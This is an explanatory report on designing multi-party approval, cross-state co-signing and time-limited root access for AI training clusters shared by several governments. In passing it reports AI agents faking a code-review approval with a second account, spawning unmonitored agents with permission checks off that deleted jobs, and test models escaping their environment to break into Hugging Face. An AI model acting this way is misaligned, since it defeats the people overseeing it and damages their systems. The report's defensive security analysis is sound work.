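# Multi-party authorization and break-glass access on shared AI training clusters

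## Who can change a training cluster, and why one approver is not enough

A training cluster is a large group of computers that work as one machine to train an AI model. Training takes weeks or months of nearly continuous computation, which adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. A cluster normally has one owner, whose administrators can change almost anything on it. If several states train a model together on one cluster, staff from those states hold that power. A partner state is a state that takes part in the training and has staff on the cluster, and the host state is the partner state that has the machines on its territory. Each partner state has reason to want a guarantee that no other state, acting alone, can copy the model, change it or shut down the work.

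Large technology companies face a smaller version of this problem, since one administrator can do great damage through malice, a mistake or a stolen password. One of their answers is multi-party authorization, which allows an action to run only after someone other than the requester approves it. How well this would work for governments depends on what administrators can access and whom they obey.

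### The layers of a cluster

The bottom layer consists of accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic of training, and hosts, the servers that contain the accelerators and feed them data. During a run, the model's weights are in the accelerators' memory, usually split across many hosts. A host's administrator can replace the training program with an altered one, copy files the machine can access, or switch the machine off. Copying a large model from live memory would normally require access to many hosts at once.

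Each host also contains a much smaller computer, the management controller, which staff use to restart the machine or reinstall its software remotely, even when the operating system has crashed. The controller, the network cards and the accelerators all run firmware, low-level software that starts before the operating system. Someone who controls this layer can load altered firmware or start the host from a different copy of its operating system, so management controllers provide a way around any approval system that runs above them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) groups these controllers with the tools that manage firmware, the internal network and the placement of work into one "management plane", where a compromise can spread across a whole cluster.

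An engineer submits a job to the job scheduler, specifying the program, its settings, the data it needs and the number of accelerators. When enough machines are free, the scheduler assigns them to the job and starts it. A scheduler administrator can start an unreviewed job, edit the settings of a waiting job, or cancel a running one.

Storage holds the training data and the checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's weights and training state that let a run resume after a machine fails. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that a checkpoint is therefore also a portable copy of the model. A storage administrator can copy a checkpoint, delete it, or replace it with an altered one, so that the run continues from the altered model after its next restart. The administrator can also add or remove documents in the training data.

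The software on all these machines comes from a code repository, which stores the source code and its change history, and a build system, which turns that code into the packages the machines run. An administrator of the repository can merge a change without review. An administrator of the build system can insert code into a package as it is built, which is harder to spot because the inserted code doesn't appear in the source that reviewers read.

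The last layer is the identity service, which issues accounts and login credentials and records group membership. Its administrator can create an account, add it to a privileged group, or reset a colleague's credentials. This layer is the most sensitive for approvals because a person who controls two accounts can request a change with one and approve it with the other. An AI agent tried this in July 2026, in a test by the UK AI Security Institute with the usual safeguards off. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of a document from the AI company Anthropic, the agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project and used a second account it controlled to fake the approval.

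### Copying, altering, stopping

The powers above lead to three harms, and they differ in how soon anyone notices and in whether anyone can undo them.

Copying the weights cannot be undone. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that a stolen copy is entirely outside the developer's control, so whoever holds it can remove the safety measures or use it for further AI research. The only natural obstacle is the size of the weights. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes weights of several terabytes and network limits that make moving them out slower and easier to notice.

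Alterations to the model or its training include poisoned data, changed training code, swapped checkpoints and corrupted test results. Delaney and colleagues class these as sabotage and warn that they may be hard to detect and can compound from one generation of models to the next. The project can repair an alteration only after somebody finds it. A partner state may well find sabotage more tempting than theft. If the agreement already entitles it to the finished model, it gains little from stealing a copy but possibly a great deal from a model that secretly favours it.

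Stopping the run is easy to notice and often recoverable if a good checkpoint survives. It can also happen without malice. In an incident described on rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started others with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. No monitoring covered these agents, and staff learned of them only through the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

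Delaney and colleagues instead list direct misuse third, in which an insider uses a capable model to build weapons or attack networks. Direct misuse concerns who may use a model, whereas the three harms here concern who may change or copy what is on the cluster.

### Root access and the rules around it

Most of the powers described so far come with root access, which is full administrative control of a machine, including the power to change its software and logs. Control of the logs matters most for a joint project, because a person with root access may be able to remove the evidence of what they did.

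Least privilege means giving every person, program and machine only the access its task requires. A hotel key card, for example, opens only the front door and one room. *Design for Least Privilege*, a guide to practice at Google by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, recommends sorting access by the damage it could do. In their example, reading or writing data that is open to the whole company carries a low risk, but access to the underlying infrastructure carries a high risk for every category of data, including that open data. Almost all the work of training cluster administrators involves this high-risk access.

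The same example allows no permanent access for the most sensitive category. Permanent access is called a standing privilege, a power that a person holds all the time, whether or not they are using it. An employee who keeps the stockroom key on his own key ring has a standing privilege, and anyone who steals the key ring gains the same access.

Multi-party authorization requires a second person to approve a privileged action, much as some company cheques need two signatures. The person who asks for the action is the requester, and a person who approves it is a co-signer. The rule is useful even when both are honest, because a co-signer can also catch typing errors.

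Any such rule can fail at a bad moment, for instance when the approval system is down during a fault. Companies therefore keep break-glass access, an emergency route that bypasses the normal approval system. Barrett and colleagues explain that the name comes from fire alarms with instructions to break the glass in an emergency. This exception is manageable inside one company, but on a shared cluster it could become a single-state bypass, which is any way for one partner state to do alone what the approval rule is meant to prevent.

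### From one rogue employee to one government

Companies design these controls against failures that start with one person, account or program. Barrett and colleagues ask engineers to imagine what damage they could do if they were malicious, and whether they could cover their tracks. Barrett and colleagues also expect audits to catch misuse by malicious operators, outsiders with stolen credentials, and rogue software. A second approver helps in all three cases because the co-signer is a different person with a different account, and is probably unaffected by whatever compromised the requester.

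A second signature protects a cluster to the extent that the second signer's reasons for refusing are separate from the first signer's reasons for asking. Suppose, for illustration, that one administrator in a hundred would take part in a forbidden change. If the requester and co-signer are independent, both will be willing in one pair out of ten thousand. But if both answer to the same ministry and would obey it, and there is a one in a hundred chance that the ministry orders the change, the pair fails one time in a hundred, just as a single administrator would.

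Applying this to a joint cluster is an inference from company practice, and several other company safeguards also look weaker there. Delaney and colleagues sort the evidence about insiders into means, motive and opportunity. Companies deal with motive by vetting staff before hiring them and watching for worrying behaviour afterwards. On a shared cluster, a partner state would presumably vet its own nationals, and the people who pass would be the ones most loyal to it. Deterrence is also weaker, because an employee who steals from his company risks dismissal and prosecution, while an official who acts on orders can expect protection at home. So is review after the event. Barrett and colleagues recommend that the auditor be a teammate, a manager or someone else who knows the work, and on a national team that person may have received the same instructions. Of the three factors, a joint project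 can still do most about opportunity.

A co-signer from the same state still guards against mistakes, stolen accounts and colleagues who act for private gain. Officials within a government also disagree, and an order that two people must carry out is more likely to be refused or leaked than an order to one. But the partners would be unwise to count on his signature as protection against his own government. A co-signer from another partner state is better placed to refuse, but intelligence services recruit foreigners, and a state that wants a second signature can try to buy or coerce one.

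### Where a leading developer draws the line

A company's threat model lists the attackers that its defences should stop, so it shows whether existing controls are meant to address this problem. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the threat model for AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, a set of safeguards that Anthropic first applied in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. The security safeguards protect model weights against criminal groups, terrorist organizations, corporate spies, "basic insiders" and state-sponsored groups whose attacks do not single out the company. The threat model excludes sophisticated insiders, state-compromised insiders and nation-state attackers.

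The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because Anthropic defines it by access, not skill. A basic insider has no access, permanent or temporary, to systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has permanent access to them or can request it for a limited time. The same document describes a two-party control under which an employee who needs the weights must get a second person's approval, so everyone entitled to make that request belongs to a category that the standard does not commit to stopping. Anthropic claims only that the control makes the compromise of any one user account less likely to expose the weights. On a joint cluster, nearly every administrator sent by a partner state would count as a sophisticated insider, and each would have a government's backing.

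Several newer documents have kept the exclusion, but the reason given for it has changed. The policy in force in May 2025 excluded state programmes that target the company, including those that work through a compromised insider, on the ground that testing should confirm that the model would add little to their ability to do harm. In February 2026 Anthropic said instead that defending against sophisticated insiders and nation-state attackers needs security investments beyond what it had achieved. According to rud.is, the August 2026 risk report still excludes both groups and adds that, in Anthropic's view, no frontier developer currently has that level of security.

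That last claim is one company's opinion of its rivals, and it has little independent support. In a guide to what developers should report to regulators, Delaney and colleagues write that even leading developers acknowledge they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service. The only example they cite is Anthropic's February report. Public evidence may remain scarce because they also recommend that companies describe their insider defences to regulators in a confidential annex. They reasonably argue that a published description would help a malicious insider.

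Anthropic plans to go beyond its present protections. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as updated on 19 October 2026, it aims by January 2027 to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for concerning behaviour by insiders. By July 2027, it aims to harden its internal systems considerably against attempts to compromise model weights or training. These targets do not change the scope of ASL-3.

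Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) recommends a much stronger standard for the whole industry once AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. A developer should then be able to argue that even malicious insiders with maximal access could not use its systems to cause a catastrophe. Meeting this standard would probably require controls that bind everyone up to the chief executive. Anthropic expressly declines to commit to it alone.

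The same recommendation contains an exception that partner states might want to use. Anthropic suggests that developers who are all subject to a credible safety regime need not treat one another as threats to their model weights, and a treaty between partner states could be such a regime. But the exception covers only theft, not alteration or stoppage, and it applies only if the regime is credible. On a shared cluster, that credibility would depend largely on whether each state can check that no other state is able to act alone on the machines.

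## How a quorum approves a privileged action

Suppose a storage fault damages the latest checkpoint of a joint training run, and an engineer from one partner state wants to replace it with a backup copy. The repair is routine, but the same command could insert an altered model into the run. The partners therefore require a quorum, which is a set number and kind of approvers. The quorum works only if the machine does exactly what the approvers agreed to. It gives no protection if the engineer can apply an approval to other actions, use it twice or forge it.

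### From request to log entry

Barrett and colleagues describe most parts of an approval protocol, but in separate places and for one company's servers. Combining those parts into a protocol for a joint cluster is an inference from their account.

The process often starts when the engineer sends the command and the storage server rejects it because his role alone does not allow it. Barrett and colleagues suggest giving trusted staff a token with the refusal, a code that identifies the failed attempt and lets them ask for a second person's approval. The engineer then files a request containing his identity, the exact action with all its settings, the target machine, the reason, an expiry time and a random number unique to that request. The reason works best as a reference to an incident ticket, because software can then check that the incident exists and concerns this checkpoint.

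The request should identify the backup by its contents. A request to load "the newest backup" is dangerous because someone could swap in a different file after the approval. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint.

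The co-signer reads the request on her own device. The device should look up the target's fingerprint in the shared log, an append-only record of which every partner state holds its own copy, and show her what it matches, such as a checkpoint that the run saved on Tuesday. She couldn't identify the target from the fingerprint alone. If she agrees, the device calculates a hash of the whole request and signs that hash with a private key that never leaves the device. Only this key can produce the signature, which anyone with the matching public key can verify. The signature is Sign(k, H(R)), where k is the private key, H is the hash function and R is the request (requester, action, settings, target, reason, expiry, random number). The device must calculate H(R) from the request on its screen. If it signed a hash that a server had sent, the server's administrator could show her a harmless request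 and collect her signature on a different one.

The storage server makes the final check, because it carries out the action. It recalculates H(R) from the command it is about to run, verifies the signatures, checks the expiry time and confirms that the signers meet the quorum for this kind of action. If a central approval service made these checks and sent the server only the result, the service's administrators could approve anything. Google's design for its riskiest operations comes close to this. A separate service signs a statement that the user saw and acknowledged the request, so the machine relies on the service's key rather than the user's. That is reasonable inside one company. On a joint cluster, the people running the service would belong to one of the partner states, so the signature should come from the co-signer's own device.

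The server then stores the random number and rejects any later request that contains it. Without this step, the engineer could run the same approved command a week later and roll the training run back to Tuesday's state. Each server keeps its own list of used numbers, so a request addressed to "any storage server" could run once on each server. Barrett and colleagues avoid a similar problem when they roll out new settings to many machines by having a central rate limiter issue a separate signed token for each machine, valid only for a limited time.

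Finally, the server writes the request, the signatures and the result to the shared log. It should log refused requests too, so that the partners can see if someone has put the same odd request to four co-signers in turn.

### Approving an action or approving access

Companies often use multi-party authorization to approve broad access rather than single commands. A colleague approves an engineer's entry into a group with access to production systems, or the use of a powerful role, and the engineer can then work without further approval. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) describes two-party control of this kind, in which nobody has persistent access to critical environments and staff must ask a coworker for time-limited access, giving a business justification. Anthropic wanted these controls on all systems used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models, and said it was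 implementing them itself.

Requiring approval for access stops a lone intruder from getting in, but does little to control what an approved engineer does afterwards. A co-signer who approves two hours of administrator access "to repair the checkpoint" has no say in which file the engineer copies into place.

Barrett and colleagues prefer small interfaces that each do one job. Their example is delivering a new settings file to a group of web servers. An automated tool with a full login can deliver the file, but it can also shut the servers down, start a different program on them or read any data they can reach. A small interface for this job accepts only a settings file. They rate the full login as poor for both auditing and limiting privilege, and the small interfaces as good for both. A second person approving a call to such an interface can be much more confident about what she is authorizing.

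For the damaged checkpoint, the small interface would accept one instruction, to replace a named file with a named backup on a named server. The signature over H(R) then covers everything that will happen. A signature over "administrator access for two hours" is just as hard to forge, but it specifies almost nothing about what will be done with that access.

The drawback is that somebody has to write and maintain an interface for each routine privileged action, and no list of these actions will be complete. Barrett and colleagues accept broad approval for very unusual actions that have no workflow. They also describe a compromise for emergency repairs, in which the administrator works through a closely monitored intermediate machine and a peer may have to approve each command. A joint project could use this compromise, with a peer from another state, for everything its small interfaces do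 not cover. It would be slow, and a co-signer who approves a script must still be able to read it.

### The freedom to refuse

According to Barrett and colleagues, a second approver catches mistakes, deters attackers, who risk discipline or detection, and makes an attack harder, because the attacker must compromise another person or write a change that passes review. If the company keeps permanent, tamper-resistant records of the reviews, investigators can use them later. Customers may also be more comfortable knowing that no single person can make a change. In a joint project, the partner states are in a similar position to customers, and reassuring them is the main reason for the control.

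Quick approval by one colleague also helps during an incident, when an engineer may have no time for the normal code review or the review system may be down. It lets him act without giving him broad power to act alone.

Quorum approval depends on co-signers who sometimes refuse. Barrett and colleagues warn that an engineer may not feel able to reject a suspicious request from a manager, a senior colleague or someone standing at the engineer's desk. They advise companies to make sure, before building the system, that both the technology and the social dynamics allow a refusal, because otherwise the system is "of little value". They suggest letting approvers refer a decision to a security team afterwards, or having independent auditors check all or a share of the approvals of a certain type.

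These remedies only partly carry over to joint clusters. A co-signer may face a request from an ally's most senior engineer while thousands of accelerators sit idle, and her own government may want to avoid a dispute. She also needs the requester's colleagues to approve her own requests later, so the two sides may start approving each other's requests without reading them. An audit team from several states could send harmless test requests that a careful co-signer should reject, and measure how many are approved. Letting co-signers refuse without giving the requester a reason would also help.

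### A second device as well as a second person

An intruder who can impersonate both the requester and the approver can get a privileged action approved alone. Barrett and colleagues see this as a key weakness of multi-party authorization in large organizations, where everyone uses the same centrally managed workstations. An attacker who can break into one workstation can probably break into several, then send the request from one and the approval from another.

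An older approach gives each person two workstations, one for email and browsing and a trusted one for sensitive work. According to Barrett and colleagues, this is expensive and hard to sustain once management's attention shifts. Google's alternative is three-factor authorization, in which the requester starts the operation on a managed workstation and must then confirm it on a specially secured mobile phone. Phones are easier to lock down than general-purpose computers, and users tolerate more restrictions on them.

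Three-factor authorization protects against a broad compromise of workstations, but not against an insider, who can confirm their own request. Multi-party authorization protects against a single insider or a single compromised workstation. Barrett and colleagues therefore combine the two by having the requester confirm by phone and a second person give a simple web-based approval. They consider this a very strong defence for little extra effort.

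On a joint cluster, securing only the requester's phone leaves the co-signer's approval open to forgery. If the host state manages the workstations and also supplies the requester, he can confirm on his phone as instructed while his colleagues forge the foreign co-signer's web approval from her workstation. The co-signer needs a secured phone at least as much as he does, and her own state should supply and manage it. The first three rows of the table follow from Google's account, and the last two are inference.

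| Threat | Second person approves on the web | Requester confirms by phone | Both | Both, and a foreign co-signer signs on her own state's phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One malicious insider | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| One compromised workstation | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Many compromised workstations | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Two insiders under orders from one government | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
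| A state that supplies the requester and controls the workstations | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

Even the last column depends on the foreign co-signer being honest and attentive, and on the machine that checks her signature running the right software.

### What the standards ask for

The best-known formal version of the two-person rule is in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that many federal contractors must follow. Its control AC-3(2) requires dual authorization, meaning approval by two authorized individuals, for privileged commands or other actions that the organization chooses. NIST suggests rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion. An earlier wording, which the security company Tenable reproduces, exempted immediate responses needed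 for public or environmental safety. NIST now only asks organizations to consider the risk that a two-person rule creates in such cases.

Two officials from the same ministry would satisfy AC-3(2), even if the approvers rotate. The control also doesn't specify whether the requester may be one of the two approvers, so a joint project would have to decide that itself.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) builds on the NIST catalogue to address a much stronger adversary. Security Level 5 (SL5), a term from a 2024 RAND Corporation report, means protection that could plausibly withstand the top-priority operations of the world's most capable states. The draft describes such an operation as comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that includes security staff from AI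 companies and wants such companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Version 0.1, a preliminary draft from March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare. MATS, a research training programme, says the team is now prototyping mock SL5 data centres with leading AI companies.

The draft adds three things to NIST's text on dual authorization. It highlights operations that involve the protected models or the cryptographic keys that guard them. It requires at least one of the authorizers to be a custodian for any operation on the weights. It also calls for technical enforcement, either through a multi-party approval workflow or by splitting cryptographic knowledge between people. A custodian is a staff member at the highest of the draft's five sensitivity levels, with the deepest vetting and the closest monitoring. Only custodians may enter the most protected rooms unescorted,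 and two authorized people must be present there at all times.

Split knowledge enforces a quorum by dividing a secret key among the parties instead of checking their signatures. In a common scheme, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each of three partner states receives one other point on the line. Any two points fix the line and so reveal the key, but one point is compatible with every possible key. A single state therefore cannot decrypt the weights, however many of its own staff agree, and no administrator can change this by editing a policy file. However, a machine that has reassembled the key can decrypt anything the key opens, and whoever controls that machine may keep a copy. A reassembled key is therefore closer to broad access than a signature over H(R), which authorizes one action. The most sensitive operations probably need both signatures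 and a split key.

If only the host state of a joint cluster has custodians, a host custodian and a host engineer can satisfy the custodian requirement by themselves, and no other state can work on the weights without the host's consent. Each partner state therefore needs its own custodians, and the others must accept its vetting. Thiergart and colleagues model their background checks on an American government form and leave open how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard. They also doubt that private vetting is enough against this adversary and suggest that governments may have to help, which would again leave each state vetting its own nationals.

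NIST's newer draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), recommends a technical mechanism that requires final human approval for critical actions, such as putting a model into production. The passage does not specify how many people must approve, or from which organizations. The draft also counts autonomous AI agents among the possible insiders, which is a good reason not to use them as co-signers. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that the draft is voluntary for private companies but could be included in government contracts. NIST accepted comments on the draft until 25 September 2026.

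### The cross-state rule

What a joint project needs in addition is a condition on whom the approvers answer to. Under the cross-state rule, at least one co-signer must come from a different partner state than the requester. Let r be the requester, C the set of people who have validly co-signed, and s(x) the state that person x answers to. The action may run only if

C contains some person c with s(c) ≠ s(r).

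The definition of s(x) should count a contractor as the host's if his firm depends on the host government for business, whatever his citizenship.

If three partner states have four approvers each and the requester is one of the 12, an ordinary two-person rule lets any of the other 11 co-sign, including three from his own state. A requester under orders will go straight to a compatriot with the same orders, and needs only one, so the risk is not the 27% that random selection would imply. The cross-state rule excludes all three compatriots, leaving eight possible co-signers.

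Requiring one signature from either of the other two states adds little delay. Suppose each approver answers within ten minutes with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the eight approvers in those two states answers in that time is 1 − 0.3⁸, or about 99.99%. A stricter rule might require one signature from each of the two states. The chance that at least one of a state's four approvers answers in time is 1 − 0.3⁴, or 99.2%, so the chance of getting an answer from both states is 0.992², or about 98.4%.

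These high figures depend on having four people available in each state around the clock. With one approver on call per state, the chance of a foreign signature within ten minutes falls to 1 − 0.3², or 91%, and the chance of one from each state falls to 0.7², or 49%. Keeping the request open for half an hour would raise the 49% to about 95% if each approver had another independent 70% chance of answering every ten minutes.

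A large pool of approvers also weakens security, because only approvals count. After seven people refuse a request, the requester can still ask an eighth. Suppose, again for illustration, that each approver would carelessly sign a harmful request one time in twenty, and that the requester may ask everyone on call.

| Approvers on call in each state | Honest request gets one foreign signature in ten minutes | Honest request gets one from each other state in ten minutes | Harmful request eventually gets one foreign signature | Harmful request eventually gets one from each other state |
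|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.99% | 98.4% | 34% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 99.2% | 82.8% | 19% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 91% | 49% | 9.8% | 0.25% |

Most of this problem goes away if the protocol passes a request to another approver only when the previous one doesn't answer. A refusal closes the request until a security team drawn from more than one state has reviewed it, so the first person to answer decides. When one foreign signature is required, a harmful request succeeds about one time in twenty, whatever the size of the pool of approvers, and an honest request still gets an answer almost every time.

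Whether an action needs one foreign signature or one from every state also determines who can veto it. If a rule requires m of n partner states to take part, counting the requester's own, any group of m − 1 states is too small to act, and any n − m + 1 states can block an action. With three states and m = 2, no state can act alone, and blocking takes two. With m = 3, two allied states cannot act without the third, but any state can hold up every action, which brings back one of the harms the controls should prevent. A sensible project might require m = 3 for irreversible steps, such as copying weights off the cluster, and m = 2 for repairs.

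These percentages assume that approvers act independently, but approvers from the same state often won't, because they share a time zone, public holidays and perhaps a network link to the cluster. If each foreign state is unreachable one time in ten, independently of the other, then with four approvers per state the chance of getting one foreign signature falls from 99.99% to 98.8%, and the chance of getting one from each state falls from 98.4% to about 80%. If a single fault cuts off both states at once one time in ten, the chance under either rule is at most 90%, however many people are on call.

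A government that wants a concession can cut off approvals, just as a broken cable can, by telling all four of its approvers to stop signing. Two governments can also privately agree to approve an action, which defeats the cross-state rule with m = 2 because their approvers are no longer independent. A project needs a separate plan for urgent actions when no foreign approver is reachable.

### Who may change the rule and enrol the signers

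The cross-state rule, like any two-person rule, fails if one side controls both accounts. If staff from state A run the identity service, they can create a false account for an approver from state B and register their own key to it. Every check then passes, and the log records an approval from state B.

The machine that checks a request relies on a policy, which sets the quorum for each action, and a roster, which links each approver to a public key and a state. Barrett and colleagues expect the authorization policy to become one of a company's most security-sensitive configurations, and advise reviewing the systems that supply data on roles and groups. They also praise a shared authorization framework because one configuration change can switch on multi-party authorization for selected actions in every service; presumably, one change could also switch it off.

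The NIST catalogue has controls for both problems, though again for a single organization. *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change* reproduces part of the catalogue, including dual authorization for changes to chosen system components and information. Two qualified people must approve and implement such a change, and both must be able to judge whether it matches what the organization approved. *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, reproduces the separation-of-duties control, under which the people who administer access control should not also administer the audit functions. On a joint cluster, it would make sense to go further and give the two jobs to different states.

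The cross-state version treats a change to the policy or the roster as a privileged action. Every partner state signs the first version of both. After that, a machine accepts a new version only if it has signatures from a quorum that is valid under the previous version. State A can still add a false approver to the identity service, but the storage server will ignore the entry until someone from another state has signed it.

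Changing the roster of approvers must require at least as many states as the strictest rule that relies on it. Suppose copying the weights requires all three states, but enrolling an approver requires only two. States A and C could then enrol a false approver for B and copy the weights without B. If m(action), m(policy) and m(roster) are the numbers of states needed to approve the action, change the policy and change the roster, the action is only as well protected as the smallest of the three. Regardless of the threshold, enrolling a new approver for B should require B's own signature, since only B can confirm whom it has appointed.

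Several routine tasks amount to enrolling an approver. Replacing the key of an approver who has lost her phone, or resetting her account, puts a new key on the roster. Adding a person to a group can make him an approver if the policy names the group, and recording that a contractor now works for another government changes s(x). A help desk that can do any of these on its own can fake a foreign co-signer, so each task needs approval from the full quorum.

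Removing an approver can be easier than adding one. A state should be able to remove its own approver from the roster immediately and without anyone's consent, for example after a theft or a defection, because having fewer signers cannot help it forge an approval. It must not be able to remove another state's approvers. If every state must approve an action, however, a government can also stop the work by removing all its own approvers.

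## Time-limited root access and the record it leaves

Some repairs can't be written as a single instruction for a co-signer to read and approve. If a host keeps crashing and nobody knows why, an engineer has to log in with root access, look around and try things. A foreign co-signer can approve the login, but that approval covers almost none of what he then does. The partners can still limit how long he has root access, reduce the number of repairs that need it, and keep a record that no state can secretly alter.

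### The life of one grant

Just-in-time access is a privilege that is granted on request for a stated purpose and expires automatically. Barrett and colleagues suggest temporary access where the available tools cannot control each action separately. Temporary access can follow a schedule, such as an on-call shift, or the engineer can request it each time.

Suppose host 417 drops out of a training run three times in one night. Monitoring software opens an incident ticket and assigns it to an engineer from state A. He cites the ticket when he requests two hours of root access to the host. The access system checks that the ticket is open, concerns host 417 and is assigned to him. Barrett and colleagues call this a structured justification. In their example, a customer service worker can view only the records of the customer whose case she is handling. Google's engineers describe such references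 as key to auditing at the company's scale. The check offers little protection if the engineer can create the ticket himself, so on a joint cluster the ticket should come from monitoring software or from someone in another state.

Once a co-signer from another state has approved the request, an issuing service creates a certificate, a small signed file that names the engineer, the host, the role and the expiry time. Host 417 accepts his login if the certificate carries the service's signature and has not expired. Anyone who holds the service's signing key can therefore make a certificate for any host without approval, which makes the key as powerful as all the root passwords together. To prevent this, host 417 should also verify the co-signer's signature, as the storage server did for the damaged checkpoint.

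The certificate expires after two hours, but the engineer's access may continue. Common remote-login software checks a certificate only when a connection opens, so an open session can outlast it. The host also checks expiry against its own clock, which a person with root access can turn back. The connection should therefore pass through a gateway where the engineer has no privileges, and the gateway should time the session and cut it off.

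He may also have made changes that outlast the session. Two hours is enough time to add a second account, install a new login key or schedule a program to run next week. The project can remove most such changes by wiping host 417's disk after every root session and reinstalling approved software, although this doesn't remove altered firmware. Wiping is more practical on a training host than on most servers because the checkpoints and data are usually in separate storage.

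Finally, a reviewer compares the session with the ticket. Barrett and colleagues note that temporary access makes review easier because the logs show who had access when and which jobs keep requiring it. They also recommend automated tests of what each role should and should not be able to do. On the cluster, one test could try yesterday's certificate on host 417, and another could try a valid certificate on host 418.

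### Counting privileged hours

Forty administrators with standing root access have a combined 40 × 24 × 365 = 350,400 hours of privileged access a year. If nobody had standing access and the project instead issued 15 two-hour grants a week, the total would be 15 × 2 × 52 = 1,560 hours, or 0.45% of the original. Each grant would also cover only one host, while standing root access on a cluster of 2,000 hosts normally covers all of them.

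Limiting root access to on-call shifts alone would achieve most of this reduction. If each of three partner states kept one administrator on call around the clock, with root access for the whole shift, the total would be 26,280 hours, or 7.5% of the original. That is still about 17 times the total with on-demand grants.

Time limits on root access help most against stolen credentials. A thief who obtains an administrator's password at a random moment usually won't be able to get root access with it. With 30 hours of grants in a 168-hour week, nobody has root access at least 82% of the time, and an alarm can treat any root login when no grant is active as an attack. The limits hinder an engineer under orders from his government much less, because he can wait for a real fault on the host he wants, or cause one, and then make a request that looks legitimate.

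A time limit also constrains some harms more than others. Anthropic hopes eventually to set its limits on outgoing data so low that a thief would struggle to copy the weights before being detected. Suppose the weights take up four terabytes and the limit is 50 megabytes a second. Copying them out would take about 22 hours, so a thief would need 12 two-hour grants. Replacing a checkpoint or killing a job takes minutes, so a two-hour limit doesn't prevent either.

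The count so far leaves out software accounts. Schedulers, monitoring agents and update tools often run with root access on every host, day and night. Ten such accounts would have a combined 87,600 hours of root access a year, 56 times as many as all the grants to people. Barrett and colleagues warn that if an automated tool logs in to web servers with broad rights, stealing its credentials is equivalent to compromising all the servers. If a joint project puts its engineers on two-hour grants but leaves these accounts alone, its programs still have standing privilege.

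### What AI developers have put in place

Anthropic's two-party control applies the just-in-time pattern to model weights. As Anthropic described it in May 2025, any employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key and provide a justification. A second party must then authorize the access at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited period. The company says this also leaves its security staff with less to monitor. It doesn't say how long the period is or who can be the second party.

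Anthropic's 2023 proposal was broader, covering more than the weights. The company argued that even young AI companies without large resources could implement it, and that governments could require it of their suppliers. The 2023 scope suits a joint cluster better, because an administrator can poison training data or cancel a run without access to the weights. In its 2026 safety roadmap, Anthropic also set a target of keeping central, AI-searchable records of its critical development work by January 2027.

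OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes a similar system, AccessManager, which sends each access request to the approvers that policy assigns to that resource. Access to storage that contains model weights needs approval from more than one person, and grants for sensitive resources expire unless someone renews them. An AI model suggests narrower roles to staff who would otherwise request a broad one, and people check the suggestions. The description doesn't cover what a renewal requires. If the holder can renew with one click, the grant is effectively a standing privilege, so a joint project should treat each renewal as a new request.

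OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which documents how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, also lists multi-party approval and detailed logging among the protections for unreleased weights. It states only that the company "may" monitor and log the provision of access through interfaces.

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) lists the changes that followed in its research environments. The company removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, and it was still improving its collection and monitoring of security logs. It reported that its new security standards as a whole had caused great cost and delays to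 its research.

The August post doesn't specify how many privileges there were or whether they belonged to staff or software. At least some probably belonged to software, since the surrounding measures all restrict what AI workloads can reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes isolated environments that restrict the model's own privileges. Either way, OpenAI still had standing privileges to cut in 2026, two years after it described expiring grants. Such privileges probably build up again as engineers add services and workloads, so the partners would need to count them regularly.

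All this comes from the companies' own accounts. None of the companies reports how often approvers refuse requests, which would be the most useful figure for judging whether requiring a second person's approval makes a difference.

### Why an approved session is hard to supervise

A person with root access can use every function of the operating system. Barrett and colleagues consider such a session difficult to constrain or audit, especially if the user is trying to evade the controls or an intruder has taken over the user's workstation. A log entry that records only the opening of a session at 14:05 does not show what the user did in it.

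Recording the session is of limited help. Barrett and colleagues write that a motivated and knowledgeable insider can "trivially bypass" many recording tools, and mention the command history that Unix machines keep. The user can normally switch off or edit this history. Even an unaltered history may show only that the user ran a file called "repair", which could have contained anything and which the user may have deleted afterwards. A complete transcript can also be hard to read, because the output of programs that redraw the whole screen makes sense only when replayed, and a single connection can carry several sessions at once, with their records mixed together.

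If the recording is made on the gateway, the engineer can't change or delete it, as long as his own state doesn't run the gateway. But the gateway records only what passes through it. A program he has started on host 417 can read memory or change files there without sending anything back through the gateway.

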